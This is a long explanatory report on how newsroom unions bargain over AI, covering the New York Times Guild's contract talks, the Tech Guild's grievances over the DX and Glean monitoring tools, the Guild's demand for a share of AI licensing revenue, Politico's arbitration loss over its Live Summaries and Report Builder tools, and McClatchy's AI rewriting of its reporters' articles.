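As of December 5, 2026, more than nine months after the old contract expired, there was no public sign of a new one, a strike authorization vote, or a declaration of impasse. The most recent published account of the sticking points, Phillips (2026) in *Picket Sign of the Week* from September 26, lists health care costs and protections against AI. Negotiators may have made progress since then without announcing it.

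Neither side has announced agreement on any AI term. The Guild and management both want a rule requiring consent for digital replicas, so that term may be the closest to settlement. However, it was still only a proposal in the last detailed reports, from April. The only known tentative agreement between the two sides covers disability accommodations. The table shows management's last reported position on each AI term.

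| AI term | Management's last reported position |
|---|---|
| Consent for digital replicas | Proposed its own version in February and still supported it in April |
| AI in performance reviews | Made a proposal by late April, with wording not made public |
| Human oversight | Struck out or altered the Guild's version on April 27 |
| Disclosure to readers | Had rejected the Guild's version by early April, according to Aronow |
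| Byline removal | Probably struck out or altered on April 27 |
| Share of AI licensing revenue | Probably struck out or altered on April 27 |
| AI discussion committee | Offered at the second bargaining session in January |

Most of the old contract's working conditions should remain in force while the talks continue. Unless the parties signed an extension, the contract's no-strike promise has probably lapsed, so the Guild could call a walkout. The Times's main AI rules for the newsroom are still company policy.

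The company has also continued to set rules for outside contributors on its own. In November, it told contributing photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments, because the program's AI features could affect an image without the user noticing, according to Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*.

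## The New York Times Tech Guild: a committee clause tested by monitoring tools

On May 21, 2026, the NewsGuild of New York filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge against the New York Times on behalf of the Tech Guild, which represents the paper's engineers, designers and analysts. In the grievances, the union accused management of using AI programs to monitor members' performance without notifying the union. In the charge, it accused management of withholding information about AI. The Tech Guild already had the committee clause that management had offered the newsroom in January, so the dispute gave newsroom staff an early chance to see what the clause could do.

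### What DX and Glean do

The grievances concern two tools. One, DX, is a commercial product that lets companies track their engineers' output, efficiency and use of generative AI. Its data includes pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the program. Ben Harnett, a Times software engineer who chairs the Tech Guild's generative AI committee, told Sato that the company first presented DX as a way to improve the developer experience. Management's stated aim was to measure the company as a whole. In the months before the grievances, he said, management began applying benchmarks to individuals.

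Glean, which management was also urging newsroom staff to use, searches internal wikis, Google Docs, GitHub documents and emails. An engineer might ask it which document explains how the paywall works. Harnett worried that a manager could also ask it about a person. To answer a question about his performance, for example, Glean could draw on his draft description of a new feature or his comments in a shared file. He also said Glean generates falsehoods and can send people on "wild goose chases".

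### How the data could reach a performance review

Suppose an engineer spends a week tracing a fault that stops some subscribers from logging in. She fixes it by changing three lines of code and submits one pull request. DX counts it the same as it would a trivial correction, and her manager sees that her count for the week is below a benchmark. He then uses Glean to look up what she has worked on that quarter, but it finds little because she did most of the work in conversations with colleagues. If he puts the count and Glean's summary into her review, she gets a poor rating, and a later disciplinary notice can cite the review.

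Harnett said something similar had already happened, with people in disciplinary meetings hearing that they had submitted only one pull request a week, 25% below the industry standard. Those figures imply a standard of about 1.3 a week. Over a 13-week quarter, an engineer working at that rate would fall roughly four pull requests short, which she could make up by splitting a few large changes into smaller ones.

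Harnett argued that the measures do not correlate with the quality of someone's work or the number of features they deliver, and that management's use of them amounted to "a de facto quota". In the NewsGuild of New York's announcement, he compared this to giving journalists an arbitrary quota of stories. He had the same objection to measuring how often engineers use AI or how many tokens (the units of text that AI models process) they use. Engineers who know that management is counting tokens have a reason to use AI even where it does not help.

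The Times has not publicly defended individual benchmarks, but an employer could make a reasonable case for them. Managers have to assess engineers, and a count may be fairer than a vague impression or personal preference. It could also help them spot a problem, such as an engineer who has submitted nothing for two months. The case is stronger if managers use the number as a reason to look at the work than if they cite it to an employee as a standard he has failed to meet.

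### What is documented and what the union alleges

Almost all the public evidence for this account comes from the union. The Times did not answer Sato's specific questions about how it used DX and Glean. Its spokesperson said only that the company disagreed with the grievances' "characterizations" and would respond through its normal contractual process. The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that managers look at individual engineers' data.

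The allegation about DX is the better supported of the two, because Harnett described the kind of figure that managers had cited and employees in those meetings could testify to it. The evidence on Glean is more indirect. The union told Sato that the style and format of recent disciplinary notices suggested that managers had used Glean to write them, but another chatbot or a standard human-resources template might produce similar text. Neither side has published any of the notices.

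Even if a manager did use Glean, the purpose matters. Asking it to search an employee's documents for evidence against her is much closer to monitoring than asking it to tidy the wording of a notice. An arbitrator would probably need records of the manager's queries to tell which happened.

### The contract terms at issue

The New York Times Tech Guild says its members ratified their first contract in December 2024 with 93% in favor, a month after an eight-day strike. The union told Sato that the use of DX and Glean violated several parts of the contract, including protections on privacy and monitoring, terms on job descriptions, and requirements to notify employees and bargain with them. The full wording of those terms is not public, so it is hard to judge how strong the grievances are.

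The claim about notice may depend on whether the contract requires notice of new tools or of new monitoring. The Times did tell staff about DX, so if the contract covers only new tools, management could argue that it complied. If it covers new monitoring, the union could argue that management had to give notice again when managers began to apply benchmarks to individuals. The claim about job descriptions probably follows from Harnett's point about quotas, because a weekly target could add a requirement that isn't in the engineer's job description.

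Just cause may be the most useful protection for an individual engineer, although the public accounts do not list it among the terms the union says management breached. The union won it in its first contract, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NY NewsGuild, NY Times Reach Tentative Deal on Historic First Tech Contract*. An engineer warned over her DX figures could challenge the warning under just cause, separately from the union's claims. The arbitrator would probably ask whether she had known about the benchmark and whether it fairly measured her job.

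The union's published list of violations also omits the AI committee clause. The clause would be hard to violate, since management probably complies just by attending the meetings. Neither side has said whether the committee discussed DX or Glean before the union filed the grievances.

DX may fall outside the committee's subject. Software can count pull requests without generative AI, so management could argue that most of what DX does is ordinary workplace analytics. The union's stronger claims therefore probably rest on the monitoring terms, which would apply whether or not a tool used AI. Unions have long negotiated such terms. Equitable Growth (2026) describes contracts that require employers to notify or consult workers about new technology and limit how employers may use it. Nurses, public-sector workers and professional athletes have bargained over these terms.

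### The requests for information

Before filing the charge, the union asked for information about the company's past, current, planned and "contemplated" uses of AI and how they affected employees and their work. It sent its first request on March 26, another on April 22 and a final notice on May 6. It filed the charge eight weeks after the first request.

The Times promised to respond in due course, but a late answer can also break the law. In February, the NLRB upheld a finding that the telecommunications company Qwest had unlawfully delayed or refused to provide information about a grievance, Bloomberg Law reported. The union in that case belonged to the Communications Workers of America, the NewsGuild's parent. Qwest prevailed over one of the union's requests because it showed that the information did not exist.

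The Times could use a similar defense for some "contemplated" uses of AI, if managers had only talked about them and written nothing down. That defense would be harder to make for DX, because if a manager has read an engineer's figures aloud in a disciplinary meeting, the figures exist and are plainly relevant to her grievance.

NLRB's *The New York Times Company* (2026), the docket for a charge filed on the same day, lists a single allegation, refusal to furnish information. If the union wins, the likely remedy is an order to hand the information over. The charge will not settle whether the Times may monitor engineers, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether the monitoring itself broke the contract. The union also filed a separate charge for the Times Guild, saying the company had refused that guild's own requests about AI.

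Neither the grievances nor the charge had produced an announced result by late 2026. The docket showed nothing after the early June charge, and NewsGuild of New York's *front page archives* list no ruling or settlement for either through November 17. The local usually publicizes its victories. On the day it announced the Tech Guild's complaints, it also announced a settlement for Condé Nast workers fired or disciplined after a protest. It would probably have announced a clear win against the Times, though the parties could have settled one of the grievances quietly.

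A long wait would not be unusual. An earlier charge, from October 2024 (NLRB, 2024), accused the Times of withholding information and was still open 17 months later, in March 2026.

### What the clause would give the newsroom

The committee clause would have given newsroom staff a regular chance to ask about tools like these. A Times Guild representative could have asked whether managers were using Glean to write performance reviews and, if so, asked them to stop. The known wording does not require management to give notice of a tool, change how it uses one or wait for the union's agreement. The Guild could file a grievance if managers refused to meet, but if they listened and then carried on, there would be no obvious breach.

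Union negotiators at FT Specialist had worried about this in 2023, when management first offered only to discuss changes. Isenberg, a negotiator, told Poynter that a company could hear the union's objections, reply "Hey, we discussed it with you" and then do what it had planned. The union insisted on the word "bargain", which would oblige management to consider concessions.

Two meetings a year are also too few to keep up with a tool whose use changes quickly. Harnett says DX went from measuring the company to measuring individuals within months. The ABC News contract also provides for two meetings a year, but it requires advance notice of AI systems and negotiation over their impact, according to CJR's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*.

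Advance notice alone might not have prevented the dispute over DX, because the company had announced the tool for a purpose that few engineers would oppose. The Guild would need a clause that also applied when management wanted to use existing data for a new purpose. It could also ask for a rule that keeps certain data out of reviews and discipline.

The same problem affects the Guild's proposal on performance reviews. A promise that a person will make every final decision would not address Harnett's complaint, because the manager in the meetings he described could have made the decision himself and still relied on a number that was a poor measure of the employee's work. A right to see and challenge the data would help more.

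### Whether the grievance procedure is enough

Management could reply that the Tech Guild's contract is working as intended. The union believes the company broke the contract and has filed grievances that an arbitrator can decide. If the union wins, the arbitrator could order the Times to stop using DX data in discipline and to withdraw the warnings that relied on it. On this view, general protections and a way to enforce them are enough, so the newsroom does not need a long list of AI rules either.

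A general limit on monitoring has the advantage that it can cover a tool nobody had heard of when the parties signed the contract. This partly addresses the Times's concern about writing rules for a technology that keeps changing. The procedure has also produced results at Politico. NewsGuild's *Newsletter* reports that Politico agreed in May to shut down one AI tool and not to revive another, after an arbitrator ruled the previous November that both had violated the union's contract.

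An arbitrator can enforce only what the contract contains. The Tech Guild could file these grievances because it had won terms on monitoring, notice and job descriptions as well as the committee. Journalists with only the committee clause could bring a similar case only if other parts of their contract restricted monitoring in the same way, and it is unclear whether they do.

Newsroom staff are also in a weaker position without a new contract. Unless the parties extended the old one, the Times Guild probably cannot take a new violation to arbitration, so a journalist who received a warning based on a Glean summary today might have to rely on the NLRB.

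Tech Guild members may have to wait until their next contract to get stronger AI terms. Harnett said they wanted a say in how the company used AI tools and were not trying to keep AI out. The *Grassroots Platform* of Sisson, Hoehne and Brennan-Wydra, from a slate of candidates for union office, lists "AI governance" as a possible goal for the second contract, which the slate expected to negotiate in 2028.

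## The New York Times: who is paid when articles are licensed to AI companies

In its January 2026 AI proposal, the Times Guild demanded that the Times put 25% of its net revenue from licensing content to AI companies into a fund for employees. Management refused. A licensing deal with Amazon reportedly brings the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. At the lower figure, the fund would pay each Guild member about $3,300 a year. It could pay a third of that, or nothing, if the Times first deducted the cost of its lawsuits against AI companies.

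### What the Guild asked for

The proposal covered "any net revenue" from licensing content to outside AI companies, according to TheWrap. Public descriptions of the proposal do not explain how the Times would calculate net revenue or divide the money among employees.

Isaac Aronow, the Guild negotiator, told the NewsGuild that management's counterproposal removed the payment but kept language allowing the company to sell its content for AI training. That language probably adds little to the company's rights, because under US copyright law an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their jobs. But accepting the language without a payment could make it harder for the Guild to raise the subject again before the next contract.

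Aronow wanted to settle the matter soon, arguing that it was easier "while these companies are still small", though Amazon is already large. A better reason to settle soon is that management will probably be less willing to share AI income once the Times has built it into its budgets.

### The Amazon deal

The Times announced its multiyear agreement with Amazon on May 29, 2025. The deal was its first with an AI company, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025), and covers the Times, its cooking app and The Athletic. Amazon may use the material to train its AI models and to give summaries of articles through Alexa, its voice assistant, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. The Wall Street Journal reported the price, citing unnamed people, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The price amounts to nearly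 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue.

The company's accounts are consistent with that price. The New York Times Company's *2025 Annual Report* shows that licensing revenue rose by $14.4 million in 2025, largely because of agreements with digital platforms. Seven months of payments from Amazon at the reported rate would total $12 million to $15 million. However, the accounts combine licensing with product-referral fees, commercial printing and rent from the headquarters building in one $308 million category. The Guild would therefore need either an audited figure or the right to see the AI contracts to check what the Times owed the fund.

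The income may also not last. At the end of 2025, The New York Times Company expected its existing long-term contracts for archives, other licensing and some advertising to bring in $27 million in 2027 and a total of $13 million from 2028 to 2030. That $13 million is less than Amazon reportedly pays in one year, so the Amazon deal will probably end or shrink by 2028 unless the parties renew it. The estimates may be low, however, because accounting rules let companies leave out some usage-based payments. A fund that relied on Amazon's payments could run out of money before the next union contract expired.

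It is unclear whether the Times has signed other AI licenses since its deal with Amazon. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue in the category that includes licensing grew by about $5 million from a year earlier, and The New York Times Company (2026) attributed most of the growth to licensing. The Amazon deal alone could explain that increase, because it had not begun in early 2025.

The company's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, wants more such deals. Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies* that she said of AI companies at a conference in September, "They have to pay us." She said any agreement would have to give the Times control over how AI companies used its journalism and compensation it considered fair. The Guild makes a similar moral argument about its members' work, but the Times can sue companies that use its articles without paying, while its staff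 have no such right against the Times.

### What the lawsuits cost

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and Perplexity, an AI search company, in December 2025. It accuses all three of copying its journalism without permission. In March 2025, a judge dismissed some claims against OpenAI and Microsoft but let the main copyright claims proceed.

The company reports its spending on these cases separately, as "Generative AI Litigation Costs". It spent $10.8 million in 2024 and $13.3 million in 2025. It spent $4.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $3.8 million in the third, according to *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026). These figures total about $32 million, excluding the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2025, the Times had probably spent more on suing AI companies than it had earned from Amazon.

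The Times can easily afford its legal costs. Its net income was $97.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*). But the legal costs are large compared with the licensing income that the Guild wants to share.

### The syndication analogy

Aronow based the demand on a right that Guild members already have. He said the contract entitles him to a percentage of the income if a publication in Brazil licenses one of his articles, but he gets nothing if the Times licenses "the entire corpus of work" to an AI company. The syndication percentage is not public.

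The Times's annual report gives the comparison some support. It lists syndication and licensing to digital platforms together, as parts of one operation that licenses the company's intellectual property. In both cases an outside company pays to use work that Times journalists have already done. It would be strange for a reporter to be paid when the Times sells one of her articles but not when it sells all of them together.

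But the Times also licenses articles in bulk to databases for businesses, universities and libraries, which is a closer parallel to the Amazon deal than licensing a single article in Brazil. Neither side has said publicly whether staff receive a share of the database income. If they do, the Guild's argument is much stronger. If they don't, management can reply that the Times has never shared revenue from bulk licensing and that AI is no different.

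An AI company's payment is also much harder to attribute to individual writers than the fee for a syndicated article, which has a known author and a price. An archive contains the work of current staff, former staff and freelancers, and nobody can say how much one reporter's articles contributed to a model trained on all of them. A fund avoids this problem by pooling the money, but it would work more like profit-sharing than a royalty. Depending on the rules, an advertising employee who joined last month could receive as much as a reporter with 30 years of articles in the archive, while a reporter who retired last year could receive nothing.

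The parties could treat summaries and training differently. Amazon could presumably count how often Alexa summarizes a particular article, so the Times could pay the article's author much as it does for syndication. Only the money for training would need to go into a common fund.

Unlike syndication in Brazil, AI licensing may also reduce the Times's readership. The annual report warns that people increasingly find what they want in search engines and chatbots without visiting publishers' sites, and that this has already reduced the Times's online traffic. Management could argue that the license fee partly compensates the company for lost readers, and staff could answer that their jobs depend on those readers too.

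### Management's reply

Managing editor Marc Lacey gave the NewsGuild two reasons for refusing. He said Times journalists were among the highest paid in the industry, and their salaries already rewarded them for contributing to the company's success. He also said licensing had long helped pay for the newsroom, which had added hundreds of jobs in recent years. The Times repeated the second argument to Axios in April.

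The argument about salaries reflects how most employment works. A reporter receives her salary whether or not anyone licenses her articles, and she keeps it even if the Times loses its case against OpenAI. Since the company takes the risk, it can reasonably expect to keep more of the gain. But the Times already makes an exception for syndication, and Lacey did not explain in that answer why AI licensing should be different.

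The Times and the Guild agreed on the pay scales in the expired contract about two years before the Amazon deal, so those scales are unlikely to reflect the income from it. Management could correct this by offering larger raises in the new contract instead of a fund. Whether its offer of 3% a year is enough to do that is part of the wider argument over pay.

Lacey's claim about the newsroom fits the company's accounts. The Times's spending on journalism rose by $48.7 million in 2025, more than three times the increase in licensing revenue, partly because it employed more newsroom staff and paid them more. If a journalist costs $200,000 a year including benefits, the $5 million that the Guild's fund might receive would pay for 25 journalists.

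But the Times would not have to cut those jobs to pay for the fund. In 2025 the company spent $165.3 million buying back shares, and the fund would have cost about 1.2% of its operating profit. Management can reasonably prefer to spend the money on hiring, but it has not shown that it must choose between hiring and the fund.

### What the fund would pay

If Amazon paid $20 million a year and the Times deducted nothing, the fund would receive 25%, or $5 million. If that were split equally among 1,500 Guild members, each would get $3,333 before tax. For someone earning $110,000, that is about the same as a 3% raise, but unlike a raise, the payment would stop if the Amazon deal ended.

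If the contract let the Times deduct the cost of its AI lawsuits, which was $13.3 million in 2025, $6.7 million would be left to share. The fund would receive about $1.7 million, and each member about $1,100. If the Times could also carry forward its legal costs from 2024, the total deduction would be $24.1 million and there would be nothing to share. The table shows how the result changes with the definition of net revenue, at both ends of the reported price range.

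| What the Times deducts | Payment per member if Amazon pays $20 million | Payment per member if Amazon pays $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3,333 | $4,167 |
| Legal costs from 2025 | About $1,100 | About $1,950 |
| Legal costs from 2024 and 2025 | $0 | About $150 |

Each person's share also depends on how many people split the fund. The Guild covers about 23% of the company's roughly 6,000 employees. If the Times divided $5 million among all 6,000, each would receive about $830. Staff at The Athletic would have a good claim to a share because Amazon is paying for their work too, but most of them are outside the Guild's unit.

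### Why the definition of "net" matters

Management could reasonably argue for deducting legal costs. AI companies have less reason to pay for articles if they can copy them for free, so the lawsuits may help the Times sell licenses. On that view, the legal costs are an expense of earning the licensing income, and employees who want a share of that income should help cover them.

The company's own accounting weakens that case. The company leaves the legal costs out of its adjusted operating profit because, it says, they come from "discrete, complex and unusual proceedings" and do not reflect its normal business. It would be inconsistent to tell investors that the lawsuits are exceptional and then tell employees that they are an ordinary cost of licensing. The lawsuits also protect the whole company, including its subscription business, so it would be hard to justify charging their full cost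 to the fund.

A settlement could matter even more than the deductions. Suppose OpenAI paid the Times $100 million, half for past copying and half for a license to use articles in future. If only the license counted as licensing revenue, the fund would receive $12.5 million. If the whole payment counted, it would receive $25 million, or nearly $16,700 for each member. If the Times could deduct its legal costs, it would be fair for the fund to share in any money from the lawsuits.

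The Guild could avoid most of these arguments by accepting a smaller share of gross revenue, meaning the full amount that AI companies pay. Ten percent of $20 million is $2 million, or about $1,300 per member. That is more than members would receive from 25% after the Times deducted its 2025 legal costs, and the amount would be much easier to check.

### How French law gives journalists a share

Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* have a legal claim to some of its AI income. A 2019 French law, based on a European Union directive, gives publishers a "neighboring right" to payment when online services reuse their articles. The law also entitles journalists to an "appropriate and equitable" share of that payment, but leaves publishers to negotiate the percentage with their staff.

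*Le Monde* first signed agreements based on this right with Facebook and Google, and its 2024 agreement with OpenAI followed similar logic, according to the French website DDG. *Le Monde* said it had to ensure publishers' rights applied when ChatGPT's answers referred to its articles, so an "appropriate and equitable" share of the income from those rights would go to its journalists.

The French system also depends on what counts as shared income. *Le Monde* described its revenue from OpenAI as "including a share of neighboring rights", which suggests that only part of the money falls under the law. A publisher could owe its journalists less by assigning more of an AI company's payment to something else, such as a technology partnership. If the same rules applied to the Amazon deal, they would clearly cover Alexa's summaries of Times articles, but it is less certain that they would cover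 training.

French law also ties the payment more closely to authorship than the Guild's fund would. The French payment goes to journalists and other authors whose work appears in the publication, while the Guild also represents advertising and support staff.

The French law gives journalists more bargaining power than Times staff have. A French publisher must pay journalists a share, though it can negotiate the size, and a commission can set the terms if the two sides fail to agree. Times staff have no similar right under US law, so they will receive a share of the Amazon money only if management agrees.

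## Politico: an arbitrator enforces an AI notice clause

On November 26, 2025, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its union contract by launching two AI products without notice, bargaining or human oversight. In May 2026 the company agreed to shut down one of them and not to revive the other. The contract's requirements went well beyond the discussion committee offered to newsroom staff at the New York Times, and the union could take a breach to arbitration.

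The union, the PEN Guild, represented about 270 journalists at Politico and its energy and environment publication, E&E News, at the time of the ruling. Politico belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer, whose chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, has called on staff to use AI in all areas of their work.

### What the contract required

The PEN Guild reached a deal on its first contract after 20 months of talks, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024), the PEN Guild's parent local, published the signed agreement, which runs from February 1, 2024, to January 31, 2027. One article deals only with new AI technology. It places two main duties on Politico:

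- Notice and bargaining: Politico must give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that, in the union's description, "substantively materially impact job duties or could lead to layoffs".
- Standards and oversight: any use of AI must meet Politico's own ethical standards for journalism and "involve human oversight", in the wording quoted by Tani (2025), in *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. The union describes this duty as covering AI used in newsgathering.

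Without that article, the union would probably have had no case. Elsewhere the contract gives Politico "sole discretion" over editorial and content decisions, including whether to adopt new methods of creating content. While the contract is in force, the union cannot take Politico's use of those rights to arbitration or demand bargaining over it. But Politico may introduce new technology only in ways "consistent with any provisions in this Agreement regarding the use of Artificial Intelligence".

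Under the contract, Politico can adopt a new workplace policy without bargaining if it gives the union 20 business days' notice and answers its questions. It could therefore have issued an AI policy much as ProPublica did in March 2026, but a new AI tool could require 60 days' notice and negotiation.

The notice clause does not appear to give the union a veto. If the two sides bargained in good faith and failed to agree, Politico could presumably go ahead, just as the contract expressly allows it to do when talks over changes to the employee handbook fail. The duty of human oversight would still apply after the launch.

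### Live Summaries

Politico used its Live Summaries feature to post AI-written summaries of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice presidential debate that October. The summaries appeared on its homepage, where readers could see them without scrolling. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that the summaries bypassed the normal content system and that nobody edited them. They contained factual errors, left out context and broke Politico's stylebook rules.

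One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the stylebook prohibits, and misattributed political actions, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union said Politico quietly removed these errors instead of following its usual correction procedure. The arbitrator found that Politico had not corrected the summaries. Both accounts can be true if Politico deleted the errors without telling readers.

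The convention opened on August 19, so Politico had to notify the union by June 20 to give 60 days' notice. The arbitrator found that Politico had not given the required notice for either product.

### Report Builder

Politico developed the second product, Report Builder, with Capitol AI and launched it in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, its premium service. A subscriber could enter a question and receive a report of about 500 words, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico journalists. No editor reviewed the reports.

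Staff tested the tool by asking what two made-up groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. In the reply Tani quotes, the basket weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal in the House and the plumbers supported a bill on taxing tips. The tip bill was real, and the tool had apparently taken facts from genuine reporting and attached them to the invented groups. It also added a citation, which could lead a subscriber to assume that a Politico journalist had reported on the basket weavers.

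Few subscribers would ask about imaginary lobbyists, so the tool would fail less often in normal use than in this test. An earlier mistake was more worrying because an ordinary question could have produced it. A report on abortion in Indiana referred to the "potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Politico had broken the news of the coming decision. The tool may have used old articles as if they were current.

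Politico's product team corrected some of the errors journalists reported, including the one about *Roe*. The company told Tani that a customizable summary of its content had been subscribers' most requested feature and that they were "thrilled with the early results" of the test.

The union later dated its grievances over both products to August 2024. The Report Builder grievance probably came after that, since the tool launched in March 2025 and Tani reported that the union had filed a complaint in 2025.

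### The argument that Report Builder was outside the newsroom

At the arbitration hearing, which began on July 11, 2025, Politico argued that its normal editorial standards did not apply to these experimental tools. Its main witness on this point was deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, quotes Nieman Lab's account of the transcript. Asked whether he would publish some of Report Builder's faulty output as articles, Schatz said no, because the information did "not reflect reality". He argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. MediaPost quotes him saying he would not publish a report as an article "because it's not an article".

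This defense had a reasonable basis, since publishers run many services that journalists do not edit, such as search pages and databases, and the PEN Guild's contract covers only editorial employees. But it was risky because Politico used the lack of editorial review as evidence that Report Builder was not journalism. If the arbitrator decided that it was journalism, the same fact would show that Politico had broken the oversight rule.

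The arbitrator disagreed. NewsGuild's summary of the decision gives his findings more fully than his reasoning. He noted that the reports had headlines, cited journalists' bylined work and contained "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. These findings suggest he cared more about what subscribers received, and whose reporting it drew on, than about which department had built the tool. If he had accepted Politico's distinction, a publisher could have avoided its AI clause by having engineers build a product and telling editors not to review it.

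The defense was even weaker for Live Summaries, which covered major political events on Politico's own homepage, and it is hard to see that coverage as anything other than news.

### Why Politico owed the union notice

Politico's leaders had also said that Report Builder did not replace journalists' jobs and was more like a search engine for existing articles. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a search engine directs readers to text that an editor has already checked, while Report Builder generated new text and introduced some of its mistakes in doing so.

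The clause also covers tools that materially affect job duties, so Politico could owe notice even if the tool replaced nobody. Live Summaries clearly did a reporter's or editor's work. Report Builder's effect on job duties is less obvious, because subscribers used it, and journalists had no formal role in producing the reports.

The union's lawyer, Amos Laor, linked journalistic integrity to reporters' reputations, their relationship with readers and their ability to do their jobs. On that view, a tool that attributes false claims to a reporter's articles affects her work even if her daily tasks stay the same. She might have to explain to a source why a Politico report citing her story had misrepresented him. The arbitrator may have accepted this argument or relied on something narrower. But he found that Politico should have given notice of Report Builder, so he must have thought the tool's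 actual or possible effects were serious enough to require notice.

Politico also stressed that Report Builder was still in testing, and the tool carried a warning saying so. The warning was useful to subscribers but did little for Politico's case under the notice clause, which applies before Politico introduces a tool. If a publisher could launch any product as a test without telling the union, it would rarely have to give notice. With 60 days' notice, union members might also have found some of the errors earlier. After the launch, they taped printouts of the tool's mistakes to a wall in Politico's office in Rosslyn, Virginia.

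The union may have known about Report Builder in advance, because Semafor had reported on the plans in 2024. But the contract promised the union an opportunity to bargain, which a news story would not have provided.

### What counted as human oversight

"Human oversight" could mean that people design a tool and fix the problems users report, a standard Politico met at least for Report Builder. It could also mean that an editor checks the text before readers see it. The arbitrator emphasized that nobody edited the summaries or reviewed the reports, which points to the stricter meaning.

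MediaPost describes Politico's LETO tool, apparently the software behind Live Summaries, as subject to editorial control. But LETO updated so quickly that editors could barely keep up, and it put factual and spelling errors on the homepage. If LETO did produce Live Summaries, Politico could not satisfy the clause by putting editors nominally in charge of text they barely had time to read.

The Politico arbitrator did not have to decide how much checking is enough, because he found no editorial review of either product. Another arbitrator could reasonably accept random sampling, which the New York Times uses for its Echo summaries. The Politico arbitrator also limited his criticism of the technology, writing that AI "as used in these instances" could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work.

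### The settlement in May 2026

The shutdown came from a settlement that the union and management negotiated after the ruling. They met repeatedly over several months, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. In May 2026, about 21 months after the first grievance, Politico agreed to close Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. The union's announcement does not mention any payment to journalists.

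Neither side has explained why Politico closed Report Builder instead of changing it. The oversight rule is a likely reason. Politico could have made up for the missing notice by waiting 60 days and bargaining. But oversight might have required an editor to check every report before a subscriber received it, and the tool's main attraction was producing them instantly.

There is no public sign that Politico challenged the ruling in court. Soon after the ruling, its chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honor the contract. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) includes their full statement, which also made clear that they would continue to adopt AI. They said new AI products were already changing how people found news and that Politico did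 "not plan on being left behind". They promised staff regular updates on competitors' use of AI and quarterly question-and-answer sessions.

Politico's management had a fair point that a 60-day wait is a disadvantage when competitors can release a new product every few weeks. But Politico had agreed to the wait when it signed the contract, and it announced its company-wide approach to AI in August 2025, while the arbitration was still under way.

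### How far the ruling reaches

The case shows that a newsroom union can enforce an AI clause when the clause specifies what the employer must do. The arbitrator could check whether Politico had given 60 days' notice and bargained, and whether anyone had reviewed the text. The Tech Guild's committee clause and ProPublica's looser promise of human involvement would have given an arbitrator much less to check.

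The ruling does not bind other newsrooms, or even another arbitrator reading a similar clause. Unions can cite it as an example, but small differences in wording could change the result. The NewsGuild quotes a clause at The New Republic that lets staff use generative AI as a "complementary tool" in editorial work but not as the primary tool for creating that work. A union with that clause could have objected to Report Builder even if Politico had given notice and the reports had been accurate, but it would have had to show that the reports were editorial work.

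Ziff Davis's labeling rule addresses that problem more directly. It covers any AI content in a publication that also carries union members' bylines, no matter which department produced it. However, the rule only requires a label, so the company could still publish the content.

Several unions at the newspaper chain McClatchy have filed grievances under clauses that require notice of major technological changes, CJR reported. An arbitrator in those cases would have to decide whether a particular AI tool is a major change, which the Politico ruling does not settle.

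The factual errors made the Politico case easier to win and to explain to the public. If the tool had been more accurate, the union could still have argued that Politico had to give notice and provide human oversight, since neither duty depends on how many mistakes a tool makes. But an arbitrator might be less willing to support a shutdown if the only problem was a missed notice deadline.

Politico's journalists may also have less protection soon, because their contract expires on January 31, 2027. It states that management's editorial rights continue after that date, as does the union's right to arbitrate over layoffs caused by outside contractors. Unless the AI article contains similar wording or the parties extend the contract, the union might be unable to take a new AI product to arbitration in February. The union could still argue before the NLRB that the AI limits remain in force, because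 management's continuing right to introduce technology is subject to them.

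## McClatchy and USA Today Co.: bylines on stories rewritten by AI

In early 2026 McClatchy, a newspaper chain in about 30 US markets, began using an AI tool to turn its reporters' published articles into new ones. The union contract at each paper largely determined whether a reporter's name appeared on the AI version. Reporters at the *Sacramento Bee* used their contractual right to withhold their bylines, but the paper kept publishing the AI versions without their names. The Times Guild was seeking a similar right at the New York Times.

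### How the Content Scaling Agent works

McClatchy's tool, the Content Scaling Agent (CSA), runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude. An editor gives it links to one or more McClatchy articles, then chooses up to five target audiences and a length of 200 to 1,500 words. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, the CSA can turn an article into a bulleted "What to Know" summary, a longer explainer with Google-friendly phrases, or a script for a short video.

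The *Miami Herald* used it on a story about Publix, Florida's leading grocery chain. On April 9, the paper published an article of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about the chain's scales, which customers had used to weigh themselves for decades and which Publix might now retire. Eight days later, the *Herald* published a "What to Know" version that broke the article into bullet points and linked back to it. The new version was 212 words, including a note about the use of AI.

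The short version let readers in a hurry get the main points and gave the *Herald* a second chance to attract people to Cohen's work. But it left out about four-fifths of the text, and someone other than Cohen decided what to keep.

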